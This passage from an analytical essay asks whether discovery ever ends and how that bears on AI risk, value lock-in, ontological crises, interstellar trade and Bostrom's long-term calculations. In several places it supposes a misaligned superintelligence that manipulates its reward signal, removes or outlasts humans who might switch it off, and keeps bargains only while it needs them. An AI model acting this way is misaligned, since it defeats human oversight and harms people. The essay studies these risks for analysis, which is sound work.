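Local materials may differ too. By mass, ordinary matter in our galaxy is about 98 percent hydrogen and helium and only about 0.1 percent iron, and some small, old galaxies have far less iron. A machine might make its clips from the materials available in each region, so the same goal could produce different clips in different places. Or it might turn hydrogen into iron, as massive stars do. Fusion releases energy all the way up to iron, so the conversion need not consume energy overall. A machine that could do this would have nearly the same raw material everywhere, so further discovery could make its regions more alike.

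| Situation | What the machine builds | Are regions alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Values add up and one design is best | Copies of that design | Yes |
| Only the total has diminishing returns | Copies of that design, unless it hedges | Yes |
| Each design has diminishing returns | A mixture | If each region gets the same mixture |
| Only exact copies lose value | Endless near-copies | In all but trivial details |
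| Several owners have different goals | A different design for each owner | Only within one owner's territory |
| Materials differ | Whatever suits each place | Only if it can convert materials |

### When a goal refers to something that doesn't exist

A machine that keeps learning may discover that its goal no longer makes sense. An artificial agent plans with a model of the world, or ontology, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent adopts a better model that doesn't contain them, it can't tell which outcomes are good until it reinterprets the goal. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

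His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model might not include them at all.

Physicists handled that change without much trouble because quantum theory has its own definition of temperature, which agrees with thermometers. The caloric theory of heat shows how a translation can go wrong. In the early 19th century, many scientists believed that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, and Carnot used the idea in his work on engines. If a machine from that time had the goal of getting as much caloric as possible into an insulated room, its goal would refer to a fluid that doesn't exist in later physics.

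The machine might conclude that caloric was really heat energy. Or it might identify caloric with entropy, a measure of how spread out energy is, which fits parts of Carnot's reasoning better. Suppose the room contains a tank of compressed gas connected by a closed valve to an empty tank. Opening the valve leaves total energy unchanged but increases entropy, so the machine should open it if caloric means entropy but has no reason to if caloric means energy. The machine might also decide that there is no caloric anywhere, so nothing it does can matter.

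De Blanc's main proposal is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one and then apply the old goal. Let U(o) be the value the goal gives to a state o in the old model, and let φ(o|s) be the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to o. The value of s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) × U(o)

where the sum covers every state in the old model. To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. If the agent translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the answer back, it should get nearly the same prediction as before. The two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will report.

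He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and matched the new middle position to each of the two old middle positions with a probability of about half. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end. If its goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the new middle position would have been worth about half as much as the second position.

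The method gives a sensible answer here, but de Blanc calls it ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. It also finds the translation that best preserves the old model's predictions, which may not be the one the designers would have chosen.

Another repair is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when its theory of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, does this by trying to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the signal instead. Before switching the agent on, designers could also translate the goal into every model they think it might adopt, but that helps only if they anticipate the right one. De Blanc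 suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

The problem is more serious for some goals than others. New physics is unlikely to change what counts as a paperclip, since people can recognize one by its shape and use without knowing what matter is made of. A machine that fills space with pleasure is more vulnerable because it needs a theory of which physical processes feel pleasant. A better theory might imply that billions of finished tiles feel nothing.

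Whether the goal stays fixed therefore depends partly on whether discovery ends. If the machine learns everything relevant to its goal before its probes leave, it can settle on one interpretation and send that everywhere. If discovery continues, the goal may need reinterpreting repeatedly, in places too far apart to communicate quickly.

### Would distant colonies stay alike?

A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a colony on one side would wait about 200,000 years for an answer from the other. If colonists thought a thousand times faster than we do, the wait would seem like 200 million years. In that time each colony might make discoveries that the other hadn't, especially if there is as much to discover as Nielsen thinks.

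Two paperclip-making AIs could know different things and still have the same goal. Both would want the better factory, so each would adopt the other's improvements when it learned of them. If they eventually ran out of improvements to discover, their designs would end up the same. But if their goals diverged, no amount of communication would give either a reason to copy the other's choice of tile.

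Human colonists might even want to diverge. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, highlights from his 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg imagines some people keeping a large civilization together while others leave for remote places and perhaps try different social experiments. He worries about any supposedly perfect future that requires everyone to do the same thing.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the best case for long-term stability in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023). They argue that once AI can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, building institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, will be feasible. They use "lock-in" to mean that an important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled.

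Their argument begins with storage. A digital system can keep several copies of a goal and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a year, and the system compares and repairs the copies once a year. With 3 copies, the chance that most of them flip in the same year is about 0.03 percent. With 11 copies it is about one in 2 billion, and with 101 it is about 10⁻⁷³. With 101 copies, a 10¹⁵-bit description of a goal would have only about a 10⁻⁴⁶ chance of losing even one bit in a trillion years. More efficient codes can provide the same protection with much less storage.

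The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which fails if a meteorite destroys every copy at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and later across space, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. Accurate copying also limits evolution, because natural selection needs variation, and colonies that start with identical goals and never miscopy them have little.

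Perfect copying can't prevent changes that come from learning. If an AI's goal is a separate file that the rest of its mind consults, it may be able to learn anything without altering the goal. But human values seem to be mixed up with habits, intuitions and beliefs, and an AI's might be too, in which case learning could change them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention ontological crises as an especially difficult case.

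One proposal for dealing with value drift is for an institution to keep the original minds. When a hard case comes up, the institution would start fresh copies of a mind with the original values, describe the situation to them in different ways, and let them discuss it. It could also reset working systems often, test them in simulations, and have less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. If the copies reach different conclusions because they heard the same facts in a different order, their values may be drifting.

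This would be hard to manage across a galaxy. The institution would do best with a central authority to interpret its goal, but a remote colony would have to wait up to 200,000 years for a ruling. If the colony relied instead on local copies of the original minds, those copies would know different things from copies elsewhere and might reach different conclusions. Finnveden and his coauthors suggest giving all colonies an agreed procedure for settling such differences when they meet. That could reconcile the colonies' future plans, but by then they might have built very different things.

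Several conditions have to hold for lock-in to work.

- The builders have to solve the alignment problem well enough to give AI systems the goals they intend. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive to run, because a dominant institution could ban less reliable competitors.
- The institution needs uncontested military and economic power, at least at first, and has to use it to stop anyone from building a rival.
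- It must not meet aliens who are already more powerful.

Finnveden and his coauthors are confident about storage and keeping power, but less sure that an institution could prevent all drift. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They argue only that this is feasible, and they set aside whether stable institutions are possible after misaligned AI has taken over. In the tiling scenario, a rogue superintelligence might well have the necessary power, but it would still have to align the minds in its own probes.

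Stability also doesn't guarantee uniformity. One of their examples of a goal an institution could preserve is keeping future decisions democratic. An institution that preserved only that rule for a billion years might govern planets that had almost nothing else in common.

Lock-in does suggest a way to get a tiled universe even if discovery is endless. An institution that feared drift could stop research in philosophy, or stop all technological progress, so that it never met a case its goal didn't cover. Its designs would then stop changing because it had stopped looking for better ones. A paperclip maker still far from the best design would give up a great many paperclips by doing this. It would prefer to study engineering and avoid only discoveries that might disturb its goal, but it would need some way to recognize those before making them.

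### Trade between civilizations that know different things

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that civilizations that explore different parts of the tech tree would gain enormously from trade far into the future, because each would have technologies the others had never found. Nielsen asked whether that would make friendliness more rewarding, and Patel agreed.

Both then raised doubts. Nielsen said that ideas spread fairly easily, so a difference in ideas might not last. A difference in manufacturing capacity could last longer, because a civilization may know how to make something but lack the factories and skills to do it. He also pointed out that chimpanzees can do interesting things, but we don't trade with them. He said that when one group is much more powerful than another, it very often tries to dominate the other instead of trading with it.

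Economists use comparative advantage to explain why a producer that is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specializing in whatever it is least bad at. Patel replied that this doesn't guarantee the producer will earn enough to survive. Horses may have a comparative advantage over cars at something, but few people would pay what it costs to keep a horse in San Francisco. Roads that suited both horses and cars would also be expensive to build. Similarly, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than we do might find it too costly to include people in its work.

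Patel expects the largest gains to come from trading information, which is hard to produce but easy to check and send. Some know-how, such as what workers in Chinese factories have learned by experience, is hard to send today, though he thinks this might change if AI systems did the work. Nielsen said that would depend on whether manufacturing became uniform, so that a recipient could make anything from its description. Superintelligent civilizations might well have machines that can do this, and then they would differ mainly in which designs they had.

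Trade in designs is harder to sustain than trade in goods, because a buyer needs each design only once and can pass it on to others. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out a related problem in 1962: buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it. A seller could get around this by demonstrating what a design does without revealing how it works. But once the seller had sent the design, it couldn't make the buyer pay, and a buyer who paid first couldn't make the seller send it.

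Two civilizations could instead keep sending each other new discoveries, and each could stop if the other did. Neighbors can cooperate this way much more easily than distant civilizations. Suppose two civilizations are 10 light-years apart and one stops sending. The other notices 10 years later and stops too, but its earlier messages keep arriving for another 10 years, so the cheater gets 20 years of discoveries without sending any in return. Across the whole Milky Way, it would get 200,000 years' worth.

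The exchange also depends on both sides expecting more discoveries. If they knew which discovery would be the last, neither would gain by sending it, because nothing would come in return. Neither would then have a reason to send the one before it, and the same reasoning could rule out every earlier exchange. Cooperation would be easier to maintain if the end were uncertain, and easier still if discoveries never ran out. So trade can survive when only designs differ, but only while both sides expect valuable new designs, and trading would make the two civilizations more alike.

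Whether a stronger civilization would attack instead depends partly on whether it could win. Sandberg thinks war favors defenders when they are spread far apart, since they have time to move before a missile arrives. Attack is much easier around a single planet, where everything is close. Distance could protect a weaker civilization, though its discoveries would also take longer to reach others.

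A powerful paperclip maker might have a selfish reason to leave a neighbor alone. Suppose it controls a thousand galaxies and its neighbor has one of the same size. Conquest would increase the paperclip maker's output by 0.1 percent. It would gain more from peace if the neighbor's discoveries increased its output by more than that, and if it couldn't make the same discoveries itself after taking over the galaxy. If it controlled a million galaxies, the discoveries would only need to increase its output by more than one part in a million. But once nothing useful was left to discover, it would gain more by turning the neighbor's galaxy into paperclips.

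## What the assumption changes in arguments about risk and the long-term future

The neighbor in that example had a galaxy's worth of discoveries to trade. People on Earth would have much less to offer a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goal conflicts with what we want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a machine to kill everyone, and they don't assume it finishes science first.

### A dangerous machine that never stops learning

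*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends with star-sized minds partly to convey the stakes, according to the book's website, which adds that it doesn't matter how close to the physical limits the machine gets. This is right about the danger to people. A machine that wanted us out of the way would need much better technology than ours, but that technology could still be far from the best possible. The European armies that conquered most of Africa before 1914 had machine guns and steamships but no antibiotics, computers or nuclear weapons.

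Endless discovery could even give a machine a reason to expand, since research uses matter and energy. If the returns to research were logarithmic, each doubling of the machine's resources would bring the same gain, so it would always have a reason to double them again. But a machine whose goal required only one new proof a year could work in a small laboratory forever.

An expanding machine might leave the Earth alone. Less than one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light falls on our planet, so a machine with a Dyson swarm would lose almost nothing by letting us keep that light. A curious machine might value studying us more than the light. However, the machine would start out on Earth and need our materials long before it had a swarm, and people might try to switch it off or build a rival. Curiosity is also poor protection, because a machine could record everything it wanted to know about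 us and then take the planet apart.

Slow discovery would give people more time only if it delayed the discoveries the machine needed to defeat them. Suppose finishing science takes 10,000 years, but after five the machine can run its own mines, power stations and chip factories. People would have some power over it during those five years, but the remaining 9,995 wouldn't help them.

| Possible effect of slow or endless discovery | What would have to be true |
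|---|---|
| The machine expands in order to learn | More matter and energy keep producing discoveries it values |
| People get more time | The machine can't defeat them without the slow discoveries, and they notice the danger and use the time |
| People can bargain | They control something the machine needs and can't take by force or fraud |
| The bargain lasts | Something still makes the machine keep its word once it no longer needs them |

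The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a machine that needed human laboratories for a century might treat people well only for that long.

### The cost of waiting

People who care about the long-term future sometimes worry about delay instead, because stars are burning with nobody using their light. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many lives each second of delay costs. He starts with about 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. With advanced nanotechnology, a computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind might take 10¹⁷. All those computers could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If a life lasts a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. (The arithmetic gives 3 × 10²⁸, but at this scale the difference hardly matters.)

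Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that a computer could be a person. If each star supported 10 billion biological humans, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives a second. A third estimate, by Milan Ćirković, is much higher, but Bostrom does not rely on it because no known technology comes close to what it assumes.

| Estimate | Lives lost per century of delay | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
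| Ćirković's | At least 10⁴⁶ | Productive use of all the order the supercluster is losing |
| Simulated people | 10³⁸ | Nanotechnology, star-powered computers and minds that run on them |
| Biological people | 10²³ | Travel between stars and homes for 10 billion people around each |

The first two figures depend on very advanced technology, though even the second uses only designs that engineers had already outlined. The third depends on far less advanced technology.

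Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. He calculates that, for someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives, cutting the risk of extinction or a similar disaster by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. None of the figures in the table affects this result. If the galaxies' resources last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses 1 percent of them, whether each star supports 10 billion people or a quadrillion times as many. Ord's estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach would justify an even longer delay, about 50 million years per percentage point.

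The comparison assumes that later years are worth about as much as earlier ones. That is reasonable once technology is mature, but if people never stop learning how to make life better, later years will be worth more. A delay that stops both research and expansion then deprives a civilization of its last and best years. The next table shows the longest delay worth accepting to remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, if the resources last a billion years.

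| How the value of a year changes as people learn | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 10 million years |
| It grows as the logarithm of time | 9.5 million years |
| It grows in proportion to time | 5 million years |
| It doubles every century | 1.5 years |

Only the last row threatens Bostrom's conclusion, and it requires value to double ten million times. Karnofsky's growth calculations make that very hard to believe. In the other rows, safety easily outweighs the years or decades by which anyone could realistically delay technology. If the civilization delays only expansion and continues its research, it loses its earliest and least valuable years instead, and the acceptable delay in the third row rises to 100 million years.

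The conclusion also holds if variety matters and becomes harder to add as the population grows, because Bostrom assumes only that some significant part of what is good increases with the number of good lives.

Fast discovery matters much more to someone who cares only about people already alive, because those people will die if medicine advances too slowly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. In his simplest model, launching it immediately increases life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

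This argument depends on rejuvenation medicine, not on finished science. If the medicine took 30 years to develop and people kept dying at a constant rate, about 47 percent of those now alive would live to use it, and the acceptable risk would fall only to about 94 percent. If superintelligence never stopped aging but added 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would be 33 percent. If everyone now alive would die before the medicine arrived, a longer lifespan could not justify exposing them to any risk.

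In Bostrom's more detailed models, AI may get safer with time. Under many assumptions, the best course in these models is to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before full use. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationism of Bostrom's paper abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's paper sets aside people who don't exist yet, who make up nearly everyone counted in *Astronomical Waste*. A reader who accepts both calculations still has to decide how much those people matter.

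### Is the distant future easier to predict?

Bostrom claims that predictions needn't get worse the further ahead they reach, and gives the example of a traveler whose arrival is easier to predict than her route. He suggests that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict because natural science, particularly cosmology, can study it. Some of it is, including that distant galaxies will move out of reach whatever anyone invents and that stars will burn out, although a civilization that could take stars apart might change when they do.

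He bases his predictions about technology on his completion conjecture, which implies that people will eventually gain every important capability we can already show to be possible.

If discovery never ends, the traveler has no destination. Suppose she wanders at up to 5 kilometers an hour. After one hour she is somewhere within 5 kilometers of her starting point, and after five hours somewhere within 25, an area 25 times as large. We know less about where she is with every hour, but we can still rule out most of the world. Similarly, we could still expect people to develop many of the technologies we can foresee, and never to exceed the speed of light if present physics is right. But the further ahead we looked, the more technologies they would have that we couldn't predict.

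Even with a complete list of capabilities, we wouldn't know how people would use them. Bostrom says that gaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. One civilization could turn a galaxy into paperclips while another with the same finished technology left it as a nature reserve. Which happens may depend on an accident in how an early machine acquired its goal, the kind of detail Bostrom considers hard to predict.

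Another of his arguments doesn't assume that science will be finished. He considers a future in which civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers without ever rising much above today's level. Each cycle could end in extinction or in a breakthrough to a far more advanced condition, such as a population over a trillion or a life expectancy over 500 years. If the combined chance of these outcomes is even 1 percent per cycle, the chance that the pattern lasts 500 cycles is less than 1 percent. So we can be fairly confident that things won't stay as they are, but that is a much weaker claim than the tiling scenario.

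### Would finished science be safe?

A civilization that had finished science could be sure that nobody would stumble on an unknown danger. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The physicists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. More than a thousand people suffered serious exposure to radiation.

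Bostrom gives several reasons to think that humanity may be passing through a critical period, after which it could last for an extremely long time. One is that people might develop most revolutionary technologies within the next few centuries, and any that were bound to destroy us would have done so by then. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom calls this kind of danger a step risk, while Ord calls it a transition risk. A state risk, by contrast, builds up for as long as a situation lasts. If new transitions kept bringing new dangers, the critical period would never end.

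Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", which he defined in an earlier essay as simple, inexpensive recipes that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. A cheap way to make very large antimatter bombs would be an example. We know of no such recipe today, but he thinks people will probably find one eventually if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would speed this up.

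He doesn't argue for this in detail, and explains why it is hard to do so. If people can describe a route to disaster today, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence, and publishing the details might help someone follow it. That is a fair explanation, but it gives a skeptic nothing to test. Several centuries of science have produced no recipe for ruin, which is some evidence that such recipes are rare among easy discoveries, but little evidence about discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

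Completing science would not remove the danger from recipes already known. People have understood nuclear weapons for more than eighty years and still live with the danger. Nielsen calls a recipe dominant if it is extremely difficult to defend against, whatever other technology people have. His example is a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible. The only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it. Once science was complete, it would be too late for that, and the only safeguard left would be to control who could use the recipe.

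Finished science is in one way more dangerous than endless science, because people who eventually gain every important capability will gain the terrible ones too, and can only choose the order. If Nielsen is right that most of the tech tree will stay unexplored, many recipes for ruin may never be discovered, and a civilization could choose to explore safer parts.

Endless discovery doesn't make disaster certain, even if every century brings some new danger. Whether disaster is certain depends on how fast the risk per century shrinks, just as the total value of discoveries depends on how fast the value of each new one shrinks.

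| Chance of extinction in the nth century | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent every century | 37% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1) | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(n + 1)² | 50% | 50% |

Spreading through space could make the risk fall quickly, because most disasters would be local. Colonies on opposite sides of the reachable universe would be so far apart that not even light could travel between them, so a disaster at one could not harm the other. A tiling machine with no rivals would also face no threat from small groups, though it could still have an accident like Castle Bravo.

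A risk that never falls also weakens the case in *Astronomical Waste* for accepting very long delays. At 1 percent a century, a civilization can expect to last about 10,000 years, not billions. Removing a single 1 percent risk adds only about 100 years, which would still justify a delay of a few decades. Halving the risk in every century adds 10,000 years, so a civilization would gain far more from lasting reductions in risk than from surviving one crisis.

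Nielsen reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He defines the alignment problem as supplying enough safety to flourish while preserving humane values, and he thinks a civilization has to solve it "over and over again". If superintelligent machines replaced us, they would have to worry about their own successors. If they finished science, they might have to solve the problem only once, since they could stop building successors when they had the best possible design.

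### The stakes of a permanent settlement

A civilization that feared recipes for ruin might set up a government powerful enough to stop anyone from using one. Nielsen observes that surveillance is fundamental to fire, nuclear and aviation safety, but that it gives the watchers power over everyone else. He hopes for systems that limit what the watchers can learn, such as ones that screen DNA orders while the orders remain encrypted. He says nobody yet knows how to build such systems so that they reliably protect humane values.

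Permanently adopting a bad design could be as bad as extinction. Bostrom counts a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as an existential disaster, even if humanity survived under it. The methods that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe for preserving an institution would also work for a cruel one.

Lock-in by well-meaning people is also risky if they still have something to learn about what is good. If Britain had permanently locked in its laws in 1800, it would have kept the slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807. *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor's review of a book by Bostrom, argues that past changes in culture and values suggest we are far from any stable culture that would satisfy most people. If moral discovery ends at some point, a civilization could wait until then to make its values permanent. Otherwise, any permanent set of values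 will contain some mistakes, though they might be small.

Waiting would lose very little value by the standards of *Astronomical Waste*. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a thousand years of discussion would be worthwhile if it improved the eventual outcome by more than one part in 5 million. But those years would have to be safe, and the governments and companies involved would have to be willing to wait.

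### What would be left to do

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligence were safe, technology were mature and no practical task needed human effort. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which even self-improvement becomes pointless. In the deep case, tiny robots can exercise your body while you sleep, and an AI can put new knowledge directly into your brain.

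People who lived long enough might also run out of interesting things. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the utopia in Bostrom's book has no worthwhile science left, or only science that requires a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Bostrom isn't sure whether someone could exhaust all possible art in a billion years, but suggests that people could change their tastes to notice finer differences. He also points out that some pleasures don't depend on novelty, so your 162,330th cup of tea, on your 200th birthday, may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

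Chace doubts that such a world would ever arrive, because solving one challenge has always revealed several new ones. He prefers Kevin Kelly's idea of a "protopia", a very good world that gets a bit better every day.

If Chace is right, people would not run out of new things to learn, but they would still be redundant because a superintelligence would make the discoveries first. People could enjoy learning about the discoveries if they could understand them, as students still enjoy proofs that Euclid wrote down 2,300 years ago. Bostrom allows that the supply of "human-accessible profound truths" might be limited, and this could be true even if science as a whole had no limit. People might have to enlarge their minds to keep up.

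Someone might explore a branch of mathematics that the machines had ignored. Her results would be new, but a machine could have produced them in a moment if asked, so her work would matter only because the machines had left it to her. It would come close to what Bostrom calls "artificial purpose", his term for tasks that AI designs for people. Hammerton notes that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. If he is right, endless discovery would at least keep supplying new things to appreciate.

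Games might suffer from finished science too. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which scientists have found the perfect training program for every set of genes, so a computer can predict exactly how much each weightlifter will lift next year. That would spoil the contest, and it could happen even if mathematics were endless, because only genetics and sports science would have to be finished. Baseball would hold up better because a gust of wind can change where a ball lands, and complete knowledge of physics wouldn't let anyone forecast every gust.
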